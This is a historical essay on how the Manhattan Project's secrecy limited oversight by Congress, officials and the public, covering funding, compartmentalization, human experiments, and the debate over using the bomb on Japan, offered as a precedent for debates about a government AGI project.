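# The Manhattan Project's accountability as a precedent for a government AGI project

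## Who ran the Manhattan Project and who was allowed to know

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It is the best-known case of a government taking charge of a dangerous new technology and building it quickly, so people cite it in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of mental work. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) cites both examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a critique of the comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that their writers disagreed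 about the value of secrecy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness*, chapter *IV. The Project*, that only a government can give such powerful systems a "sane chain of command". The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, found "only the slimmest accountability" in the original project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no side on whether to build such a project and asks what safeguards it would need, including a board with binding authority over its main decisions.

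This section uses the definition of accountability from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government. An actor is accountable to a forum if the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which range from bad publicity to a veto. If no consequences are possible, Bovens argues, the actor is merely supplying information. So for each group that might have held the Manhattan Project to account, it matters what its members knew, what they could question and what they could stop.

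### From the Uranium Committee to the Army

In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany was probably working on them. Roosevelt heard the case in October and appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the Energy Department's official history, the committee could recommend research but not order it, and its first report led to $6,000 in spending.

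Control soon passed to Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution. In June 1940, Roosevelt took less than ten minutes to approve Bush's proposal for a National Defense Research Committee, which absorbed the Uranium Committee and dropped its military members. Bush barred foreign-born scientists, including Szilard, from membership and stopped further publication on uranium. A year later Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development by executive order, again without a vote in Congress. Bush ran the office and reported directly to the White House.

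The main delegation of authority came on October 9, 1941, when Bush took the findings of a British study, the MAUD report, to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. The report estimated that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Roosevelt told Bush to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could work and what it would cost. Production could begin only with further approval from the president, a real check that he alone held. Broad policy went to a small group known as the Top Policy Group: Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, Bush, and James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy on the uranium work. When Roosevelt returned Bush's next report in January 1942, he added a handwritten note advising Bush to keep it in his own safe.

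Bush's research office couldn't build factories, so he negotiated a handover to the Army Corps of Engineers. In June 1942, according to the Energy Department's OSTI, Bush set up the S-1 Executive Committee, a group of scientists, to supervise research, while the Army took over engineering, procurement and the choice of sites. The first Army officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, moved cautiously, and nobody had authority to settle disputes between the soldiers and the scientists. On September 17 the Army gave the whole project to Leslie Groves, the engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, and six days later it made him a brigadier general.

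On the day of that promotion, Stimson convened a meeting that created the Military Policy Committee to supervise Groves. Stimson had wanted seven or nine members but accepted three after Groves insisted that he could keep three people well informed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Military Policy Committee*. Stimson first named Groves as the Army's member, according to a Y-12 plant history, but the seat eventually went to Major General Wilhelm Styer, so Groves was not formally a member of the committee that supervised him.

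| Body | Members | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Top Policy Group, from October 1941 | Wallace, Stimson, Marshall, Bush, Conant | Broad policy, subject to Roosevelt, who alone could authorize production |
| S-1 Executive Committee, from June 1942 | Conant (chair), Briggs, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Eger Murphree, Harold Urey | University research and pilot plants; technical advice on production |
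| Military Policy Committee, from September 1942 | Bush (chair), Conant (his alternate), Rear Admiral William Purnell, Styer; Groves in executive charge | All phases of making the bomb, and plans for its use |

According to a wartime status report in the National Security Archive, the Military Policy Committee had general charge of developing and manufacturing bombs "and of the plans for their use as a weapon". On November 12, 1942, it cancelled the centrifuge method of separating uranium and sent three other production methods to full scale without pilot plants. In the spring of 1943, its members discussed a first target. Groves recorded that the general view favored a Japanese fleet in the harbor at Truk, where a bomb that failed to explode would sink too deep for easy salvage.

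By Bovens's test, Groves did answer to a forum. Its members knew what he was doing, could question him and could end a line of work. But the people reviewing the project were mostly people who had built it. Bush sat on two of the three bodies, and Conant had a place on all of them. Groves also influenced what reached the president. Minutes from November 1942 in the National Security Archive show that he was assigned the first draft of the committee's memorandum to Roosevelt. Other members revised such drafts, and Roosevelt could have asked for a second opinion, but no one outside the program could have given him one.

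Vice President Henry Wallace was involved in the project early on, although his successor, Harry Truman, knew almost nothing of the bomb as vice president in early 1945. Wallace had learned of the uranium research by July 1941, attended the October meeting with Roosevelt, and in December convened the conference that confirmed the new arrangements. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the account that the government published in 1945, places Wallace at that conference with Stimson and Bush. His role may have shrunk over time. In August 1943 the Military Policy Committee agreed to clear its next report to Roosevelt with Marshall and Stimson, and with Wallace "if he is available" (Groves 1943). Wallace was included because Roosevelt chose him, and no rule required that the next vice president be included too.

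### Groves and the "need to know"

Groves had great freedom under the committee. Within two days of his appointment he had moved to acquire a site in Tennessee that Colonel Marshall had hesitated to buy, and had secured a higher priority for scarce materials. That November he appointed a four-man panel to review the production methods, with three members from DuPont, the chemical company he was trying to persuade to build the plutonium plant. DuPont told him that the chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was low. Groves still instructed the company to start design and construction on December 1, eight days before the S-1 Executive Committee met to consider the panel's report.

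Groves also had his own security service. John Lansdale, who led the project's counterintelligence group, had an office in Army intelligence but reported directly to Groves, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. When the War Department moved to decentralize counterintelligence at the start of 1944, Groves brought Lansdale's unit inside the project. He could also overrule the investigators. Groves had chosen the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have Communist ties and suggested replacing him as one option. In July Groves ordered the clearance issued regardless of that information, calling Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project".

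The project kept its secrets mainly through compartmentalization, the rule that each person learns only what their job requires. Bush's office had applied the rule to research, and the Army extended it to nearly everything. Managers divided employees into small teams and forbade them to inspect or discuss one another's work. They cut up factory blueprints so that no single sheet revealed the plant's purpose, split orders for raw materials among several suppliers, and told manufacturers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. At the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process they were running and what it produced.

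Scientists worked under similar limits. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago (the "Met Lab"), agreed on what information could pass between Los Alamos and the Met Lab. They named the people who could exchange it and ruled out several subjects, including the timetable. Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago to discuss the most sensitive questions in person.

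Groves justified the policy on grounds of security and efficiency. He believed that it made people "stick to their knitting" and reminded scientists that they were there to produce a weapon, not to satisfy their curiosity. He also applied it to officials, including members of Congress and the executive branch, whose position alone did not entitle them to access. Extending the rule to officials matters most for accountability. Legislators, unlike laboratory technicians, cannot do their job without knowing a program's purpose, because overseeing it requires them to decide what questions to ask. Under Groves's rule, the people running the program decided who needed to know.

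Many scientists thought Groves was wrong about efficiency. Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if researchers in separate compartments had been able to combine their findings. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy meant doing a very hard job with "three hands tied behind your back". Compton asked in December 1942 for more people who could work across the compartments, and even Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the Chicago agreement might be too strict.

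Szilard's estimate of eighteen months lost is a guess that nobody can check, and he was one of the policy's fiercest opponents. The slow committees of 1939 to 1941 also caused some of the delay. James Franck, a Met Lab chemist and physicist, is a better witness because he conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be unrelenting about secrecy, but still said it came at a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

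Oppenheimer obtained a partial exception by persuading Groves that the scientists at Los Alamos had to be able to discuss the whole problem of the bomb with one another, which they did at a regular colloquium. Groves could tolerate this because the laboratory was isolated. It stood on a remote mesa behind a fence, and from late 1943 censors regularly read the mail. The exception let the scientists argue about more of the project among themselves, but it did not let them discuss it with anyone new outside the laboratory.

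Most of the workforce did not have that freedom. Wellerstein writes that the project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, nearly one in every thousand Americans, and that the vast majority did not know what the work was for. Many found out when they heard on the radio that Hiroshima had been bombed. Fewer than a dozen people had any say in wartime policy on the bomb.

### How well the secret held

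The Army justified this secrecy as a way to keep the bomb from enemies and rivals, and the results were mixed. Aftergood's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) cites the project's own declassified history, which recorded more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, along with about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. The number of leaks makes the problem sound worse than it was, because investigators followed every rumor to its source and most cases seem to have involved careless talk. In 1943, for example, they looked into several Protestant ministers in the South whose sermons had mentioned the energy in uranium-235, and traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

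Soviet intelligence had sources inside the project. By February 1943 American agents knew that Communist sympathizers at the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. At the Met Lab, a Soviet agent had collected considerable technical information by the time the FBI learned of him in April 1944. The Soviets got their most useful material from Los Alamos, through Army sergeant David Greenglass and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team. Project security officers did not learn of the spying at Los Alamos until after the war, and British authorities did not arrest Fuchs until 1950.

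A "need to know" rule cannot protect a secret from someone who needs it for their work. Fuchs worked on the theory of the bomb itself and needed much of what he stole to do his job, so he would have had access to that information even if Groves had not relaxed the rule at Los Alamos.

The security staff also misjudged their own success, and no outside reviewer was there to correct them. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that when they wrote their internal history in 1944, they believed prompt action had kept any substantial information from reaching foreign spies.

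The secret did hold against Germany and Japan. In early 1944 the Military Policy Committee told the Top Policy Group that it had found no Axis espionage against the project, and investigators never confirmed a case of enemy sabotage. Wellerstein attributes much of this to weak Axis intelligence inside the United States, noting that its agents missed several high-profile leaks. If he is right, the fact that the secret held is poor evidence that Congress and the public had to be excluded, though looser rules might have allowed even a weak adversary to discover it.

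### People exposed without being told

Secrecy also kept information from people the work put at risk. In November 1942 the S-1 Executive Committee discovered that Compton, without telling the committee or Groves, was building the first experimental reactor under the stands of a sports field in the middle of Chicago. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, had calculated that a runaway reaction was unlikely, and over several days Groves and a group of scientists concluded that he was right. The reactor ran safely on December 2. The review was genuine, but it came late and only because the committee happened to find out about the reactor, and the people of Chicago had no part in it.

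In April 1945 doctors at the Manhattan Project's hospital in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, injected plutonium into Ebb Cade, a construction worker who had come in with broken bones after a car crash. By July 1947 doctors there and at hospitals in Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco had injected 18 patients, the last of them after a civilian agency had replaced the project. The doctors wanted to learn how quickly the body excretes plutonium so that they could set safety limits for workers. They did not expect the injections to benefit the patients and, with one possible exception, did not obtain informed consent.

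The reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune* in 1993. President Bill Clinton appointed an advisory committee to investigate radiation experiments on people and, when it reported in October 1995, apologized on the government's behalf. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to settle the cases of twelve people, nearly all of them dead by then, whom researchers had injected with plutonium or uranium.

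The Army did not warn the people living near the Trinity site in New Mexico before it tested the first atomic bomb there on July 16, 1945, although ranching families lived within about twenty miles. It had troops ready for an evacuation but did not order one, and it told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Five days later the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, reported to Groves that fallout had drifted far to the northeast, and advised that any future test of that size take place at least 150 miles from where people lived. The families were still drinking rainwater from their cisterns after Groves learned of the hazard.

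In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which paid people who had fallen ill downwind of the later tests in Nevada. It covered parts of Nevada, Utah and Arizona but excluded people who had lived downwind of Trinity. They became eligible on July 4, 2025, nearly eighty years after that test, when President Donald Trump signed a budget law that revived the expired program and extended it to New Mexico. The law offers $100,000 to residents who developed certain cancers, or to their surviving families.

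## Congress and the hidden money

Under the Constitution, the government can spend only what Congress appropriates, so Congress could have ended the Manhattan Project by refusing to fund it. Its members first had to know what they were funding, and Bush did not want to tell them. On December 16, 1942, he sent Roosevelt a plan for full-scale construction, with a cover letter warning that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the work. He advised the president to ask Congress in the spring for a sum to spend at his discretion.

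### Money from the Army engineers

Bush's plan, the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), estimated that the whole program would cost about $400 million. That included $150 million for a gaseous diffusion plant to separate uranium and $100 million for reactors to make plutonium. Bush conceded that too much was unknown to give an exact figure. The Army's Chief of Engineers had already made $85 million available from construction funds under his control, and Bush wanted Roosevelt to seek the other $315 million from Congress early in 1943. Until that money arrived, the engineers would sign contracts for more than they had and pay the bills from any funds they controlled.

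The plan also asked Roosevelt to let the Army promise contractors that the government would cover any loss, injury or lawsuit arising from the work. One reason was that an accident in plutonium production could cause "the complete destruction of life within a large area", though Bush's committee thought this very unlikely. Wallace, Stimson and Marshall approved the plan, and Roosevelt decided on December 28 to go ahead, as Gosling records. The executive branch had accepted a liability that nobody could estimate more than a year before it briefed any congressional leader.

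The Army then funded the project from its own budget through 1943. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the money came from a heading called "Engineer Service, Army" and from "Expediting Production", an account that the Under Secretary of War supervised. Congress had approved these funds, but most members did not know that they were paying for a bomb. This was a black budget, meaning public money spent under headings that hide its purpose.

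By early 1944 the project was too expensive to go on this way. Its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning that July, 50% more than Bush had estimated for the entire program. (The total reached about $2 billion by the end of the war.) They consulted Roosevelt, who told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties in the House and the Senate.

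### The briefings of 1944

On February 18 Stimson, Bush and Marshall went to the office of House Speaker Sam Rayburn, where Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin joined them. Stimson went through the project's history, its cost so far and the sum needed to finish it. Bush explained the science and how destructive the bomb was likely to be, and Marshall described how it might fit into the strategy for winning the war. In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators, with the War Department's budget officer standing in for Marshall. The senators were Majority Leader Alben Barkley, Minority Leader Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that handled Army spending.

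These legislators learned what the money was for and could have refused it, but they were poorly placed to question what they heard. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* congressional reporter Catie Edmondson, reports that Rayburn had never heard of Bush before the meeting. Thomas wrote in a memoir that he had never come across the word "fission". One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going, so he could not ask anyone to help him prepare. The House leaders pledged their full support and said the bomb was well worth its price. Both groups promised to keep the purpose of the money out of public discussion.

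Congress then approved $800 million under "expediting production", more than the minimum estimate of $600 million. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no questions about the item, although one senator objected to an unrelated provision. The report of the hearings covers subjects such as cadet training at length but does not discuss this item, the largest secret in the bill. Stimson had asked the leaders to prevent discussion, but Edmondson could not tell whether they had needed to act or whether nobody had noticed the item.

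Groves's postwar account, as related in the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, suggests that the leaders sometimes intervened by telling other members that such items were part of the war effort and beyond questioning. Edmondson cautions against taking everything Groves said at face value, but Rayburn, the Speaker and one of the few legislators able to question the project, told a historian a similar story about helping to protect it. He had come upon one of the briefed congressmen talking to a reporter, guessed the subject from the man's guilty face, and told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and no story appeared.

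The Statecraft interview's introduction gives the number of legislators who knew about the project as eight, while Edmondson says "seven or eight". The National Counterintelligence Center's account names three representatives and four senators at the two briefings, and no source here names an eighth legislator. Seven is the better figure for 1944, if it counts only those whom officials had told about the bomb itself.

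Even those seven seem to have kept few records. Thomas had led the Senate subcommittee responsible for the money, but when he was compiling a history for the congressional library, he had to ask General Groves, who had spent it, how the funding had passed through Congress. The contents of his letter, *The Legislative History of the Atomic Bomb Development* (Thomas, 1944), suggest a later date than the archive gives.

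### Truman's inquiry

The first serious challenge came in 1943, a year before the Senate briefing. Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, led a special committee that investigated waste and profiteering in war production. According to HISTORY.com's *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009), he came across a large, unexplained plant near Pasco, Washington, and asked its managers to testify. The plant was the Hanford works, which would make plutonium for the bomb.

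Stimson telephoned Truman on June 17. In the transcript excerpted in the blog post *Truman* (2005), he called himself one of "two or three men in the whole world" who knew about the plant. He was exaggerating, since everyone on the Top Policy Group and the Military Policy Committee also knew. Truman cut him short and said that if Stimson thought the plant was all right, "that's all I need to know". Truman was investigating Stimson's department and his committee could subpoena witnesses, but he accepted Stimson's word.

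In July Truman wrote to Lewis Schwellenbach, a former senator who had become a federal judge in Washington state, that he understood the plant would make "a terrific explosion" for a secret weapon. His committee also remained interested after the call. Late in 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that it was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state. The Office of Censorship, which had asked editors that June to print nothing about atomic energy, had the item withdrawn before it spread widely. The censorship was voluntary, but it closed off the main way an ordinary member of Congress might have learned enough to object.

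### Engel's demands and the Patterson memo

Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to deter. He often turned up at military sites, at his own expense, to look for waste. Late in 1943 the War Department talked him out of visiting the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In February 1945 he threatened to object to the project's next round of funding.

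Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson described the dispute to Stimson in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* of February 25, 1945, the best evidence of what members of Congress outside the leadership knew. Patterson wrote that when the department needed money, he and Marshall had told the House subcommittee on military appropriations about the project "in a general way", in closed, off-the-record sessions, and had explained that it accounted for the large requests under the two Army headings. Two weeks before the memo, Patterson had asked another House subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into "Expediting Production". He told its members that the project was extremely secret, that the president had ordered it and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

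Many other members had heard something from constituents, as might be expected with such a large workforce. Patterson reported rumors of great waste and "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress.

On February 24 Patterson met Engel and two friendlier Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth, in Taber's office, and brought Groves with him. Patterson told them he did not know the nature of the project. He vouched for it by saying that Bush backed it, leading companies were building it and Groves gave it all his time. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the department was spending public money on, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Much of the conversation was about land, housing and roads, which Engel could ask about because they were visible. But he could not judge from their cost whether the bomb was a sensible use of more than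 a billion dollars.

Engel's threat worked because the House was due to debate the spending four days later, and he could have caused trouble in public. Patterson proposed showing him a rough breakdown of costs, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being", and letting a few discreet legislators tour the plants. Stimson and Taber then persuaded Engel not to object on the floor by promising him a visit to some of the project's installations. On April 10 Stimson and Groves went to Oak Ridge to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen".

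Roosevelt died two days later, and Truman approved the tour. In May five members of the House Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge: Engel, Taber, George Mahon, Buell Snyder and the chairman, Clarence Cannon. Groves and Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, guided them throughout. The members came back convinced that the government had spent the money well and ready to support the next budget. Groves wrote that they even asked whether he needed more money, but Edmondson found no record of what Engel thought. No comparable group of senators saw any of the plants until after Japan surrendered.

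The claim that Congress did not know about the bomb is true of nearly all its 531 members, who voted for the money without knowing what it would buy. The seven leaders who did know could have judged the project, but they had promised to keep quiet. Some members of the spending committees also knew that a huge secret project existed. Engel was willing to make trouble, but he knew too little to challenge anything beyond the project's housing and roads. Nobody can say whether a better-informed Congress would have refused the money, though the leaders' enthusiasm suggests that it would have approved it.

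### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt also made a diplomatic commitment that Congress did not know about. In December 1942 Bush's committee had recommended giving Britain only the atomic information it could use during the war, and predicted that the British would object. They did, and on August 19, 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill settled the dispute by signing an agreement in Quebec. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing information to third parties. A joint committee in Washington would oversee the exchange of information.

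The agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the atomic bomb. Roosevelt treated it as an executive agreement, so he did not submit it to the Senate as he would have had to submit a treaty. Senior members of Congress learned its terms in May 1947, when Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson described them in a closed session. By then the war was over, and Britain had consented to the bomb's use against Japan. After Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper objected strongly, the two governments replaced the arrangement in January 1948 with one that did not require British consent.

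### Congress takes control in 1946

The destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 made the project public, and Congress had to decide who would run it in peacetime. In October, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department already had ready. It proposed a part-time commission with broad powers and a full-time administrator, who could be a serving military officer, and it set heavy penalties for security breaches. May's committee held one day of hearings, and protests from scientists forced it to hold a second. The committee approved the bill, but the full House never voted on it.

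The Senate set up its own special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut. The committee held long public hearings and wrote a different bill, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. From January 1947, a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed, owned the plants and the materials for making bombs. The armed forces kept a liaison committee that could appeal the commission's decisions.

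The act also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber and a limit on how many could come from one party. It required the commission to keep this committee "fully and currently informed", so legislators no longer relied on officials to decide whether they needed to know. The committee had its own staff and could send bills to both chambers, a power that joint committees rarely have. Compared with the seven leaders of 1944, its members had a legal right to information, time to build expertise and a way to act on what they learned.

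Over the following decades, though, many observers came to see the committee's members as promoters of nuclear weapons and nuclear power rather than detached critics, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. The 1946 act also shows what can happen when legislators write a law without the relevant facts. McMahon and his colleagues knew nothing of the Quebec Agreement when the act sharply restricted sharing atomic information with other countries, including Britain. According to Churchill, McMahon told him in 1952 that Congress would not have passed the act if it had known about the agreement.

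### What the law requires now

Congress has since written rules for the kind of secrecy that Stimson and Rayburn improvised. The main one for the military is section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code, enacted in 1987 after secret weapons spending had grown rapidly. It covers "special access programs", which are classified programs that restrict access more tightly than their classification level normally requires. The Secretary of Defense must report on them to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber and to the Appropriations subcommittees on defense. The Secretary can waive parts of this requirement, case by case, after determining that a full report would harm national security.

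| | 1944 briefings | Section 119 | Section 119 with a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | Seven congressional leaders | The defense committees | The chair and senior minority member of each defense committee |
| When | Over a year after Roosevelt approved full-scale construction | 30 days before a program starts, then every year | The Secretary can also waive the 30-day wait |
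| What they learn | The bomb's purpose, cost so far and estimated total | A description, milestones, past costs and estimated total | The same information, with the reason for the waiver |

The ordinary procedure is far stronger than anything Congress had in 1944. It requires notice to the committees that write the annual defense budget before a program starts, when stopping it is still cheap. A president who wanted to repeat Vannevar Bush's 1942 plan and start building with engineering funds before notifying Congress would have to break the law or use the waiver.

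The waiver cuts the number of informed legislators to twelve at most, close to the seven of 1944. Those twelve are better placed than Rayburn and his colleagues were, because the law entitles them to the information, whereas Roosevelt told the leaders of 1944 only when he needed more money. They also include senior members of both parties from every committee that matters. But they cannot openly explain to their colleagues why a program deserves more or less money, and the section gives the other members of their committees no right to the details. If a member had Engel's suspicions about a waived program, the leaders of his own committee could still be bound to keep the answer from him.

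## Truman, the scientists and the decision to use the bomb

When Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945, authority over the bomb passed to Harry Truman, who as a senator had taken Stimson's word about the Hanford plant. After Truman's first cabinet meeting, Stimson waited for the others to leave and told him about a project to develop an explosive of almost unbelievable power, according to Contrapunk's *Day 34 book excerpt American Arsenal* (2015).

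Stimson and Groves gave Truman his first full briefing at the White House on April 25. Groves used a back door to avoid reporters (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). He brought a 23-page report on the project's history, factories, security, funding, dealings with Britain and plans for using the weapons. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), Groves estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. He expected a uranium bomb by about August 1 and a plutonium bomb later that month, and wrote that the target had always been Japan. In a three-page memo on the longer term, Stimson warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly indefinitely and that the weapon, left uncontrolled, might destroy modern civilization.

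The meeting lasted 45 minutes at most. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, his 2025 book on Truman and the bomb, Wellerstein doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time. Groves recalled years later that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Groves's late recollections tend to flatter him, so the remark may not be exact. Truman had the power to question or stop anything in the project, but what he knew about it came from the two men running it.

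### The Interim Committee

In May Stimson appointed the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb's use and on atomic policy after the war. He chaired it, and his assistant George Harrison presided when he was away. Its other members were Bush, Conant, MIT president Karl Compton, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton, and James Byrnes, Truman's personal representative and soon his secretary of state. The project scientists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence advised the committee as its Scientific Panel, but nobody from Congress took part.

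On May 31 the Interim Committee agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". The next day it concluded that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. A separate Target Committee of officers and scientists had already spent a month choosing cities, and wanted urban areas more than three miles across. The Interim Committee gave its advice when this planning was well under way, and had no power to halt it. Stimson later wrote that he had reached the same conclusions on his own.

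Bard changed his mind, and on June 27 he wrote a memo proposing that the United States warn Japan two or three days before an attack. Historians disagree about whether he made the case to Truman in person. Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* repeats an account in which he did, but Burr notes that Bard later denied it and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

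### The Franck Report and the reply to it

Arthur Compton told scientists at the Met Lab about the committee's conclusions, and a group of them soon began work on a response, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). James Franck chaired the group, whose seven members included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the text.

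*The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, and the Soviet Union was probably large enough to have its own uranium. Secrecy could not protect American cities for long, so their safety would depend on an international agreement. Other countries would be unlikely to trust a government that had prepared such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. The group proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

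They argued that even if an agreement was hopeless, the United States would gain by delaying the arms race that would follow, because it would soon learn to make bomb material far more cheaply. An early attack would show rivals that the weapon worked and start the race sooner. The report did not rule out using the bomb on Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, complains that officials and historians have often mistaken this conditional position for a total rejection of using the bomb.

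The report also objected to how the government was making the decision, and asked the country's highest leaders to weigh the arguments and not leave the matter to "military tacticians alone". A military censor inked over the phrase and wrote "considerations, merely, of military tactics" instead, which turned a complaint about who would decide into one about what they should consider.

Compton forwarded the report to Stimson's office on June 12 with a letter in which he argued that delay would lengthen the war and cost lives. He then helped to judge the report as a member of the Scientific Panel. In its advice of June 16, reproduced in Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, the panel acknowledged that project scientists disagreed. Its four members felt obliged to help save American lives and thought that military use might also improve the prospects for preventing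 future wars. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." But they wanted the government to tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon first, and they said they had no special competence in political or military questions.

The panel's argument was persuasive in June 1945. American forces had just suffered more than 40,000 casualties on Okinawa, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff planned to land about 767,000 troops on Kyushu, Japan's southernmost main island, on November 1. The panel also told the committee that other scientists preferred a demonstration, so the committee heard the dissenters' view at least in brief. Gosling records that the committee sided with the panel on June 21. Five days later, Harrison sent Stimson a summary of the dissenters' arguments and described the dissenters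 as opposing any use of the bomb against an enemy at that time.

Truman examined the invasion much more openly than the bomb. On June 18 he met the military chiefs and civilian secretaries, asked for their opinions in turn and questioned them about casualties and Japanese reinforcements. The minutes refer to "certain other matters", which probably included the bomb, but no known document records what anyone said about them.

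### What the Met Lab scientists wanted

In July Compton had Farrington Daniels, a chemist at the Met Lab, poll the staff. Section chiefs showed the questions to staff members one at a time, and each voter put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. About two-thirds of the academic staff in the polled sections took part. Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

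| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would most effectively bring a prompt surrender at the lowest cost in American military lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
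| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides have claimed a majority by counting the 46% who chose a "military demonstration in Japan". Groves's subordinate Colonel Nichols added this group to the 15% who wanted the most effective military use, and concluded that 61% favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News & World Report* added the same group to the 26% who wanted a demonstration in the United States, and reported in 1960 that 72% favored a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender.

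Both sums are correct, but "military demonstration" is ambiguous. Kirstein explains that people used the phrase both for a limited strike on a military target and as a euphemism for bombing a city, and Daniels did not ask voters which they meant. Most voters did not oppose the bomb unconditionally, since only 13% chose an option that ruled out military use. But Nichols had weak grounds for counting the 46% as supporters of the Army's plan, because they had voted for a pause after the first use and the plan did not include one.

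### Szilard's petition

Szilard tried twice to reach a president before he turned to a petition in July 1945. Early that year he obtained a letter of introduction from Einstein to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died before Szilard could meet him. Szilard then took a memorandum to Byrnes, who refused to pass it to Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

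Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, admitted to colleagues that his petition had little chance of changing events. He wanted scientists to put their moral opposition to using the bomb on record. He argued that because the American people did not know the government faced this choice, only those who had worked on atomic power could form an opinion and declare it.

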